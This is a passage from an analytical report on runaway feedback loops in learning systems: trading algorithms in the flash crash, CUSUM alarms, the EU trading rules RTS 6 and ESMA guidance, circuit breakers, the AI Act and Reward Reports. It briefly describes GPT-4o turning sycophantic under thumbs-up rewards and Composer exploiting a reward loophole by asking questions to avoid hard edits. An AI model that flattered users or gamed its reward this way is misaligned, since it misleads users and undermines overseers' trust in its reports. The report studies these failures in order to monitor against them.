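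Only one sign appeared before every crash with available data. The balance between aggressive buying and selling varied less than usual, which suggests that orders had become persistently one-sided. Garcia Seuma compared this drop in variability with 300 ordinary moments and found that it was more extreme than 95% of them in four of the six crashes. The pattern is statistically real but would make a poor alarm, because an exchange that checked once a day for four years at that 5% threshold would get about 73 false alarms and catch four or five of the seven crashes.

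### Measures of self-triggered trading

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to estimate the loop gain of a whole market. They used a model developed for earthquakes, in which each price change can trigger others, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of price changes that each one triggers directly. If outside news causes μ price changes an hour, the total is μ/(1 − n) an hour, which has the same form as the loop formula.

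The measure n is the share of price changes triggered by earlier price changes. On 6 May 2010, n for the E-mini rose from its usual 0.72 to 0.95 at 2:45 p.m., so each piece of news was causing about 20 price changes instead of 3.6. It was already above its normal range at 2:30, two minutes before the big sell program started. On 27 April, when prices fell by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greek debt, n stayed normal. The contrast between the two days is the best evidence that such a measure can distinguish a feedback loop from bad news.

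The evidence still covers only two days. The top of the normal range was set so that 95% of ordinary readings fall below it, which means 5% would exceed it. With a new estimate every five minutes, that would happen about four times in a typical trading day.

Filimonov and Sornette estimated n in windows of up to 30 minutes, which leaves out the effects of price changes before each window. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud allowed for a longer memory and found that n was close to 1, its danger level, throughout 1998–2011, so a value near 1 cannot serve as a warning. They reserved judgement on the flash crash, where the sudden change in n over a few minutes may still mean something.

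A rival measure called VPIN, based on the imbalance between buying and selling, has caused a more heated dispute. *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2014) found that it peaked after the crash, not before. *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A Rejoinder* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2014) replied that the critics had tested a method that VPIN's inventors did not recommend. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) answered that VPIN adds nothing to a volatility forecast that already uses current volume and volatility. Any new alarm should have to pass the same test, because data on volume and volatility are readily available.

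For the crypto crash, a measure based on forced sales would probably work better than one based on price patterns. Suppose a 1% fall in price would force the sale of $500 million of positions, and selling that much would lower the price by a further 0.6%. The feedback loop then has a gain of 0.6. If traders borrow more, so that a 1% fall forces sales of $1 billion, the gain rises to about 1.2 and the next fall could keep growing. Garcia Seuma proposes something similar, but notes that Binance no longer publishes its detailed records of forced sales. Binance could do the calculation itself.

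### A cumulative sum alarm

Whatever an operator measures, it needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. The cumulative sum test, used in factories for decades, adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5), with an alarm when S reaches 5

Here z(t) is how far the latest reading lies above its normal level, in standard deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best amount to subtract is half the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The maximum keeps low readings during a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise.

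If the readings are 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1, the successive values of S are 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.8, 3.9, 4.6 and 5.2. The alarm sounds on the seventh reading, although no single reading would look alarming.

According to tables published by the software company SAS, this test gives a false alarm about every 931 periods if the readings are independent and normally distributed. An operator can also detect falls by running a second, mirror-image sum, but the pair gives a false alarm about every 465 periods. Detection takes an average of about 10 periods for a shift of one standard deviation and 4 for a shift of two.

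| One reading per | False alarm, rises only | False alarm, rises and falls | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Every 16 minutes | Every 8 minutes | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Day | Every 2.5 years | Every 15 months | 10 days | 4 days |
| Month | Every 78 years | Every 39 years | 10 months | 4 months |

The same settings would give a trading desk far too many false alarms and would detect changes in a monthly survey far too slowly. Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds two periods to the delay. With readings every second, a threshold a little above 11 would reduce false alarms to about one per trading month, with a delay of about 23 seconds. For a monthly survey, a threshold of 3 gives one false alarm every ten years and a delay of about six months. Collecting the survey weekly would help more than lowering the threshold.

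Real data are rarely independent. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, the total of a long run of readings varies about 1.7 times as much as the test assumes, and false alarms become much more common. Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. A team that tracks 20 unrelated measures every day would get one about every seven weeks, even if it watched only for rises. It would need graded alerts, like those in the dental trial, to keep people from ignoring the alarms.

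### When an alarm is too late

A disturbance in a runaway loop keeps growing until the alarm goes off, and then while staff work out how to respond. In the next table, the disturbance starts at 0.1 standard deviations, and staff need ten periods to respond. The calculation leaves out random noise.

| Disturbance doubles every | Size at the alarm | Size when staff respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 1.3 | 2.6 |
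| 3 periods | 2.5 | 26 |
| 1 period | 6.4 | 6,554 |

In the last row, the test raises the alarm on the seventh reading, which is not slow. Almost all of the damage happens during the response, so measuring more often helps only if the response gets faster too.

How long an operator has to respond depends on the loop. Suppose the system can tolerate three doublings. At the gain of 1.1 used earlier, a model that retrains every five hours takes about four and a half days to reach that limit, so an engineer has time to investigate and restore an earlier version. The two fast trading programs reach it in about a fifth of a second, which is too fast for a person to act, so the system needs an automatic safeguard, such as a circuit breaker, a cap on how much one program can sell per minute or a fallback to a safe setting.

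An automatic limit tight enough to stop every runaway loop will also interrupt some legitimate trading. Limits work better when they stop everyone at once, as the flash crash showed. A cumulative sum is still useful alongside an automatic limit, for example to detect that the limit is triggering more often than it did last month.

### What would have fired, and when

The alarms below are reconstructions from published figures and from the worked examples in earlier sections. Nobody ran them at the time, and nobody knows how many false alarms most of them would have given.

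| Case | Measurement | Likely alarm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Offers to buy below half of the morning's level | By 2:30 p.m., 11 minutes before the steep fall | Which trader or rule was responsible |
| Crypto crash | Forced sales that a 1% fall would trigger | Before the tariff news, if borrowing was already high | The news itself |
| German fuel | Speed of matching price cuts | Within months of adoption, well before margins rose | High prices without fast matching |
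| GPT-4o | Fixed test for sycophancy | Before release | Harm to a small group of users |
| Composer | Edit rate against a fixed older version | After about four releases | Bad edits at a steady rate |
| Load balancers | Autocorrelation, or a count of handovers | Within a few rounds | Conflicts over other settings |
| Oralytics | Weekly effect of a prompt | About 19 weeks after it halved | Nearly everything within one person's stay |
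| YouTube | Long-term holdback and a shared random selection | Unknown | Changes that reach both groups |

On 6 May 2010, an alarm based on a cumulative sum of price falls, updated every minute, would probably have gone off at about 2:42 p.m., only three and a half minutes before the exchange's automatic pause. The shortage of buyers was visible earlier, but it would not have been enough to predict a crash. The exchange might best have used it as a reason to tighten automatic limits for the afternoon.

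A cumulative sum would not have helped much with GPT-4o. With daily readings, it takes about four days to catch a shift of two standard deviations, and OpenAI learned of the problem from users' complaints within three. If the readings had been thumbs-up ratings, the shift would have looked like an improvement. A test with known answers could have caught the fault before anyone used the model.

In the earlier Composer example, edits fall by 5% with each release. If the edit rate's normal standard deviation is also 5%, the shortfall against a fixed older version is about 1, 2, 2.9 and 3.7 standard deviations over the first four releases. The sum passes 5 on the fourth release, after 20 hours, when the edit rate is down by 19%. The shortfall against the previous release is always about 1 standard deviation, so the alarm takes around ten releases, by which time the rate has fallen by 40%.

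In the load balancer case, a sensible alarm on the gap between the two cells could miss the fault completely. The gap swings between +100 and −100 users. If its normal standard deviation is 50, the readings alternate between +2 and −2 standard deviations, and S alternates between 1.5 and 0 for as long as the fault lasts. A sum that tracks falls instead of rises does the same. But the number of handovers per round rises by 100 and stays there, so a cumulative sum of handovers would trigger an alarm almost at once.

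In the dental trial, a fall in a prompt's effect from ten seconds to five is about 0.7 standard deviations of the weekly estimate. The alarm would take about 19 weeks to detect that fall, but each participant stayed for ten weeks. A trial of that size would have to rely on staff asking participants whether the prompts had become annoying.

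## Who is obliged to watch: rules, supervisors and documentation

The Oralytics researchers designed their own monitoring system, and Cursor and Lyft decide what to measure, but firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union have less choice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out how these firms must test, limit and monitor their programs. It adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and has applied since January 2018. Britain kept its own version in law, as the FCA's *MiFID RTS 6* shows.

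### What RTS 6 requires of a trading firm

The rules treat fixed and learned algorithms alike.

| Duty | What the firm must do | Use against a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from the live market, that the algorithm does nothing unintended and does not add to disorderly trading | Good only if the test market reacts realistically |
| Launch limits | Cap the orders, positions, instruments and trading venues of a new algorithm | Keeps an early mistake small |
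| Pre-trade limits | Block orders beyond set prices, values and volumes, and disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions | Works at machine speed |
| Real-time monitoring | Raise an alert within five seconds of a problem | Too slow for the fastest loops |
| Kill switch | Be able to cancel all unfilled orders immediately | Removes one firm from the loop |
| Stress test | Handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months | Mostly tests capacity |
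| Self-assessment | Review every algorithm and control once a year | Too slow for frequent updates |

A trading rule that can cause a runaway loop can still pass the stress test. A program set to sell 9% of volume will sell 9,000 contracts a minute when 100,000 trade and 18,000 when 200,000 trade. If the software keeps up, it passes, even though selling faster as volume rose was the flaw in the 2010 sell program. RTS 6 separately requires an algorithm to keep working properly in stressed markets, but it leaves the method to the firm. A firm that replays old price data will miss the loop, because recorded prices don't react to the test orders.

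Five seconds is quick for a person reading alerts, but two programs that respond to each other every ten milliseconds go round their loop 500 times in that period, so only an automatic limit can help. RTS 6 doesn't specify how many repeated executions the limit should allow, and much depends on the number the firm chooses. If a disturbance grows by 10% on each loop (a loop gain of 1.1), a limit of 20 executions stops the program after the disturbance has grown about sevenfold, and a limit of 50 stops it after the disturbance has grown 117-fold.

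The kill switch cancels unfilled orders but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and selling that in a hurry could disturb the market again. The firm must therefore also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder. It must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, and record each material change to its software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

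That record would give an investigator much of what they need to answer the attribution questions. But the rule is written for changes made by a person. If a policy updates itself after every trade, its behaviour changes while its code stays the same, and it is unclear which updates the firm would have to log.

### ESMA's guidance on systems that keep changing

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. The briefing is not binding, and regulators who depart from it don't have to explain why. It notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with AI.

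Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. The briefing warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tests. Suppose a firm retests only when an update changes the typical order size by more than 5%, and each weekly update raises it by 2%. No update triggers a test, yet after 20 weeks the orders are 49% larger. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, the third update would trigger a retest. Comparing Composer with a fixed older version would reveal gradual changes for the same reason.

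ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which it would be good practice to "consider retesting". This is well short of a duty to retest. The guidance also suits a firm that retrains every month better than one whose policy learns throughout the day, because the second firm would have to test the learning process as well as the current policy. It could, for example, simulate a month of updates in a falling market and examine the resulting policy.

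The briefing is stricter about pre-trade limits. EU regulators reviewed these limits in 2024 because of the 2022 Nordic crash that followed Citigroup's mistaken order. ESMA expects every firm to have hard blocks, which are limits that a trader can't override, even with somebody else's consent. A warning that a trader can click through is only a soft block. Before changing a hard block, the firm must thoroughly review its settings, and risk and compliance staff must take part in the change.

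Limits must cover the whole order as well as its slices. If the limit is $10 million per order, an execution algorithm can split a mistaken order for $1 billion into 200 slices of $5 million, and every slice passes the check. ESMA wants firms to check the running total too, partly in case the execution algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

ESMA considers it good practice for a firm to measure during the day how much its own orders move the market, and to adjust its limits accordingly. To calculate its own loop gain, the firm would then need only one more figure, its algorithm's response to a price move. If selling $10 million lowers the price by 0.1%, and a 0.1% fall makes the algorithm sell another $3 million, the firm's gain is 0.3.

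The briefing also says that certain firms generate trading signals with advanced AI, which "can include" reinforcement learning. The wording doesn't show whether ESMA knows of a firm that uses RL or was only listing possibilities.

The Dutch regulator AFM said in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (April 2026) that it would ask a number of firms and banks for their yearly validation reports in the third quarter, with AI and retesting among its priorities. The notice also reduced notification requirements, so firms now notify the AFM only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue. A firm that replaced a fixed rule with a learned policy in between would not have to send a separate notice, and the AFM might first learn of the change from a validation report, if it asked for one.

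### The gap between firms

The 55 selling agents in the opening example had a combined gain above 1, yet each could have passed its own firm's tests. RTS 6 forbids firms from contributing to disorderly trading, but no firm can test its agent against the other 54, which it has never seen.

Exchanges have separate duties under MiFID II, including halting trading when prices move sharply. They see every order on their own market, but the same share often trades in several places, and an exchange doesn't know how firms trained their programs.

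The AFM raised this problem in its April 2026 study of AI in markets. It advised supervisors to examine the interactions between models as well as individual strategies. It also called for a debate on whether supervisors need "additional possibilities to act" when those interactions disrupt trading, but didn't say what the new powers should be. For firms, it proposed stress-testing models for synchronised behaviour. It also proposed that a named person or company be responsible for every AI agent that can send orders, and for any agents that agent creates.

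One modest power would let a supervisor ask every large firm how much its programs would sell if the price fell by 1%. If 40 firms each answered $25 million, the total would be $1 billion. If sales of that size normally lower the price by 0.8%, the combined gain is about 0.8, meaning that the first fall would cause a further fall about 0.8 times as large. No firm would have to reveal its code. The answers would go out of date as the programs learned, so the supervisor would have to ask again fairly often, especially in volatile markets, when it would need the answers quickly.

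### Circuit breakers and price bands

US exchanges can already halt all traders at once without knowing how their programs work. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The first two thresholds don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onward.

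Before 2013, the thresholds for halting trading were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, according to an earlier SEC bulletin. The exchanges replaced them that year. The fall on 6 May 2010 reached about 8–9%, which was too small to trigger the old circuit breaker but large enough to trigger today's at 7%. Even so, a halt at 7% would have come when prices were already close to their lowest point.

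Under limit up–limit down rules, exchanges must prevent trades in a share outside a band set at a fixed percentage above and below its average price over the past five minutes. If a large company's share has averaged $50, a 5% band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Sales at a penny, as in 2010, should no longer be possible during regular trading hours.

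The bands catch fast falls better than slow ones because the average follows the price down. In a steady decline, a five-minute average reflects the price about two and a half minutes ago, so a share has to fall by roughly 2% a minute to reach the edge of a 5% band. A share that fell by 1.5% a minute could lose 26% in 20 minutes without triggering a pause. The bands therefore limit the speed of a loop but not its eventual size, which may be right, since a slower fall gives buyers time to arrive.

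In the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges that run the price bands found no need to adjust them for regular hours. Overnight protection will be looser. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca expect to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary bands for these sessions, based on the day's closing price and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale by 7:45 p.m. is at $96, it can fall to $76.80 overnight.

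Trading does not pause automatically when a share's price reaches the overnight band. The share's main exchange may halt trading, in which case it stays halted until the overnight session ends. Yet the SEC says these hours have historically had fewer willing traders and a greater potential for volatility. The exchanges will generally accept only limit orders at night, which should help. These orders state the worst price the trader will take, so a sell order can't be filled at a penny just because there are few buyers.

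### The Bank of England's work on AI traders

These breakers treat learning systems like any other trader. The Bank of England is studying whether AI agents require further safeguards. In her June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden said that the Bank was working on simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the aim is to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Simulation suits this question because researchers can change one feature at a time, though the results may depend on which agents they include in the simulated market.

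The Bank and its partners are also considering market-wide stops for use "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", as quoted in The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a kill switch before formal rules. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

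The Bank was preparing for a risk it had not yet found in the market. On 1 April the committee said that firms had not deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that threatened the whole system, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank was responding to members of parliament who had accused it of waiting to see what happened. They also wanted the Treasury to use its power to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under financial supervision. Such supervision could matter for feedback loops if many firms rented the same model, because only the supplier would know how many traders were running it.

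### The case against stopping the market

A trading halt can encourage the selling it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an index is down 6% and trading halts at 7%. An investor thinks the index is equally likely to recover to a 5% loss or fall further. Without a halt, the investor could sell at a 7% loss if the index fell, so the average loss from waiting would be 6%, the same as from selling now. With a halt, the investor would be stuck until trading resumed, perhaps at a 9% loss. That raises the average loss from waiting to 7%, so it is better to sell at once. If enough investors think this way, their selling triggers the halt.

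The best-known warning comes from China in January 2016, when new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rules that night. The two limits were so close together that anyone who failed to sell after the first halt might not get another chance that day. Investors had other reasons to sell Chinese shares, so the episode doesn't show how much of the selling the rules caused.

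The US circuit breakers have a wider gap between levels. They halted trading on four days in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange asked to make the pilot scheme permanent. Four days without a comparison group can't rule out a magnet effect, but they make a severe one less likely at these settings.

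Trading systems that learn could bring the problem back. The thresholds are public and stay fixed during the day, so a system that lost money in a few halts might learn to sell before the next one without being programmed to. The Bank of England's simulations could test this by including a circuit breaker that the agents can learn from.

A switch that stopped only AI traders could make a shortage of buyers worse. Suppose a market has 100 orders to sell, 40 from AI systems, and 90 orders to buy, 60 from AI systems. Switching off the AI systems leaves 60 orders to sell and 30 to buy, so the shortage of buy orders grows from 10 to 30. The US share market had a similar problem in 2010, when firms that normally bought shares paused their own systems. The switch's operator would also need to know which orders came from AI, and an order doesn't show that by itself.

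### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention feedback loops by name. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

Credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk, is an example of the problem the article addresses. If a lender's system wrongly refuses people from one district, its later training data will contain no repayments from them that could correct the mistake. The Q-learning investors who left a healthy fund had the same problem. A credit-scoring developer could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and learn from whether they repay.

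The article covers few of the cases in this report. It applies only to systems that continue to learn, so it excludes a frozen policy that fills a person's viewing history with football. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list. Ordinary video recommenders aren't on it either, although the EU reviews the list every year. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties don't specifically require them to look for loops created by training on users' ratings.

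The EU has also postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once they apply, Article 72, a less noticed provision, may be more useful for feedback loops between systems. It requires developers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. RTS 6 has no equally explicit duty.

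### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

YouTube falls under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess whether they create systemic risks, including risks to elections, children and users' mental well-being, and how their recommender systems contribute. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine companies that break these rules up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

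The Act doesn't require a long-term holdback group, so an assessment could conclude that a recommender is safe without anyone having tested whether it changes users' tastes. The Act does require these platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Users who choose that version are outside the personalised loop, but they make a poor comparison group because people who switch off personalisation probably differ from those who don't.

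Access for researchers is more promising. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request internal data for studying systemic risks, and the Commission's detailed rules give A/B test results as an example of such data. A team could ask YouTube for the results of its long-running experiments on the recommender, but couldn't make YouTube run the experiment proposed earlier, which compares two policies that differ only in their time horizon.

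The Commission has begun to enforce these duties. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it told TikTok that, in its preliminary view, the app's addictive design, including autoplay and a highly personalised recommender, broke the law. The TikTok case is more relevant to feedback loops, although regulators can object to an addictive design without showing that RL made it more addictive.

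### Mobile networks and ride matching

The AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. A program that balances traffic between mobile cells probably isn't one, because its job is to run the network efficiently, not to protect it or its users. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers more in practice. It requires telecoms operators to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and send a final report that includes the likely cause, normally within a month of that notice. An operator would therefore have to investigate if two apps brought down a network by reversing each other's settings, but probably not if they only made phones switch between cells too often.

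The AI Act lists systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. It is debatable whether this includes Lyft's ride-matching method, which scores a match mainly by the fare and by where the trip leaves the driver. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, fits better. It requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people who work through them.

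An evaluation of that kind should cover drivers' earnings, which are missing from Lyft's published results. It wouldn't cover passengers who wait longer in outlying districts. Lyft introduced its system in the United States, where no federal law creates an equivalent duty.

### Reward Reports

Even where a law requires monitoring, an outsider may not be able to tell what a system was rewarded for on a given date. To fix this, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022, documents that a company updates for as long as a system is in use. A Reward Report records what the system optimises and why, whom it affects, what its designers expect to happen, how they will check, and what would make them revise it. Each later version adds what changed and what happened afterwards.

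Nothing suggests that Cursor kept such a report for Composer, but the table shows what one could have contained. The 10% trigger is invented.

| Part | Possible entry for Composer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make code changes that programmers keep |
| Reward | Points depend on the edits made, with no loss for code not written |
| Feared side effect | The model asks questions to avoid difficult edits |
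| Check | Share of responses containing an edit, against a fixed older version |
| Reason to revise | That share falls by 10% |
| Change log | Reward altered to stabilise the edit rate, with the date and the result |

Writing the second and third rows is useful in itself, because someone who has to state that silence carries no penalty may notice the loophole. A similar report for GPT-4o would have listed the new thumbs-up reward alongside the memory changes and fresher data, and a reader might have asked how the three would interact.

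There is little evidence that Reward Reports work. The researchers wrote sample reports themselves, including one on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and others on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. No large company appears to publish Reward Reports for its products, and no study has compared teams that write them with teams that don't. The Oralytics team did something similar without using the name when it registered its algorithm in advance and later published the algorithm's faults and fallbacks.

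Regulators may also come to require fuller documentation. The AFM wants trading firms to document their model versions, retraining history, changes of objective and human interventions, and to show that safeguards still work after retraining. This would add the reward to the change records that RTS 6 already requires, but not the designers' expectations or the system's effects on other people.

A company could still omit awkward side effects from its report, so an auditor would need to compare the report with the training code and the monitoring data. Frequent retraining is also a problem, because a model that retrains every five hours produces about 1,750 versions a year, and nobody will write a thoughtful entry for each. Software could record every version, leaving engineers to explain only changes to the reward and any drift from the last version they tested.
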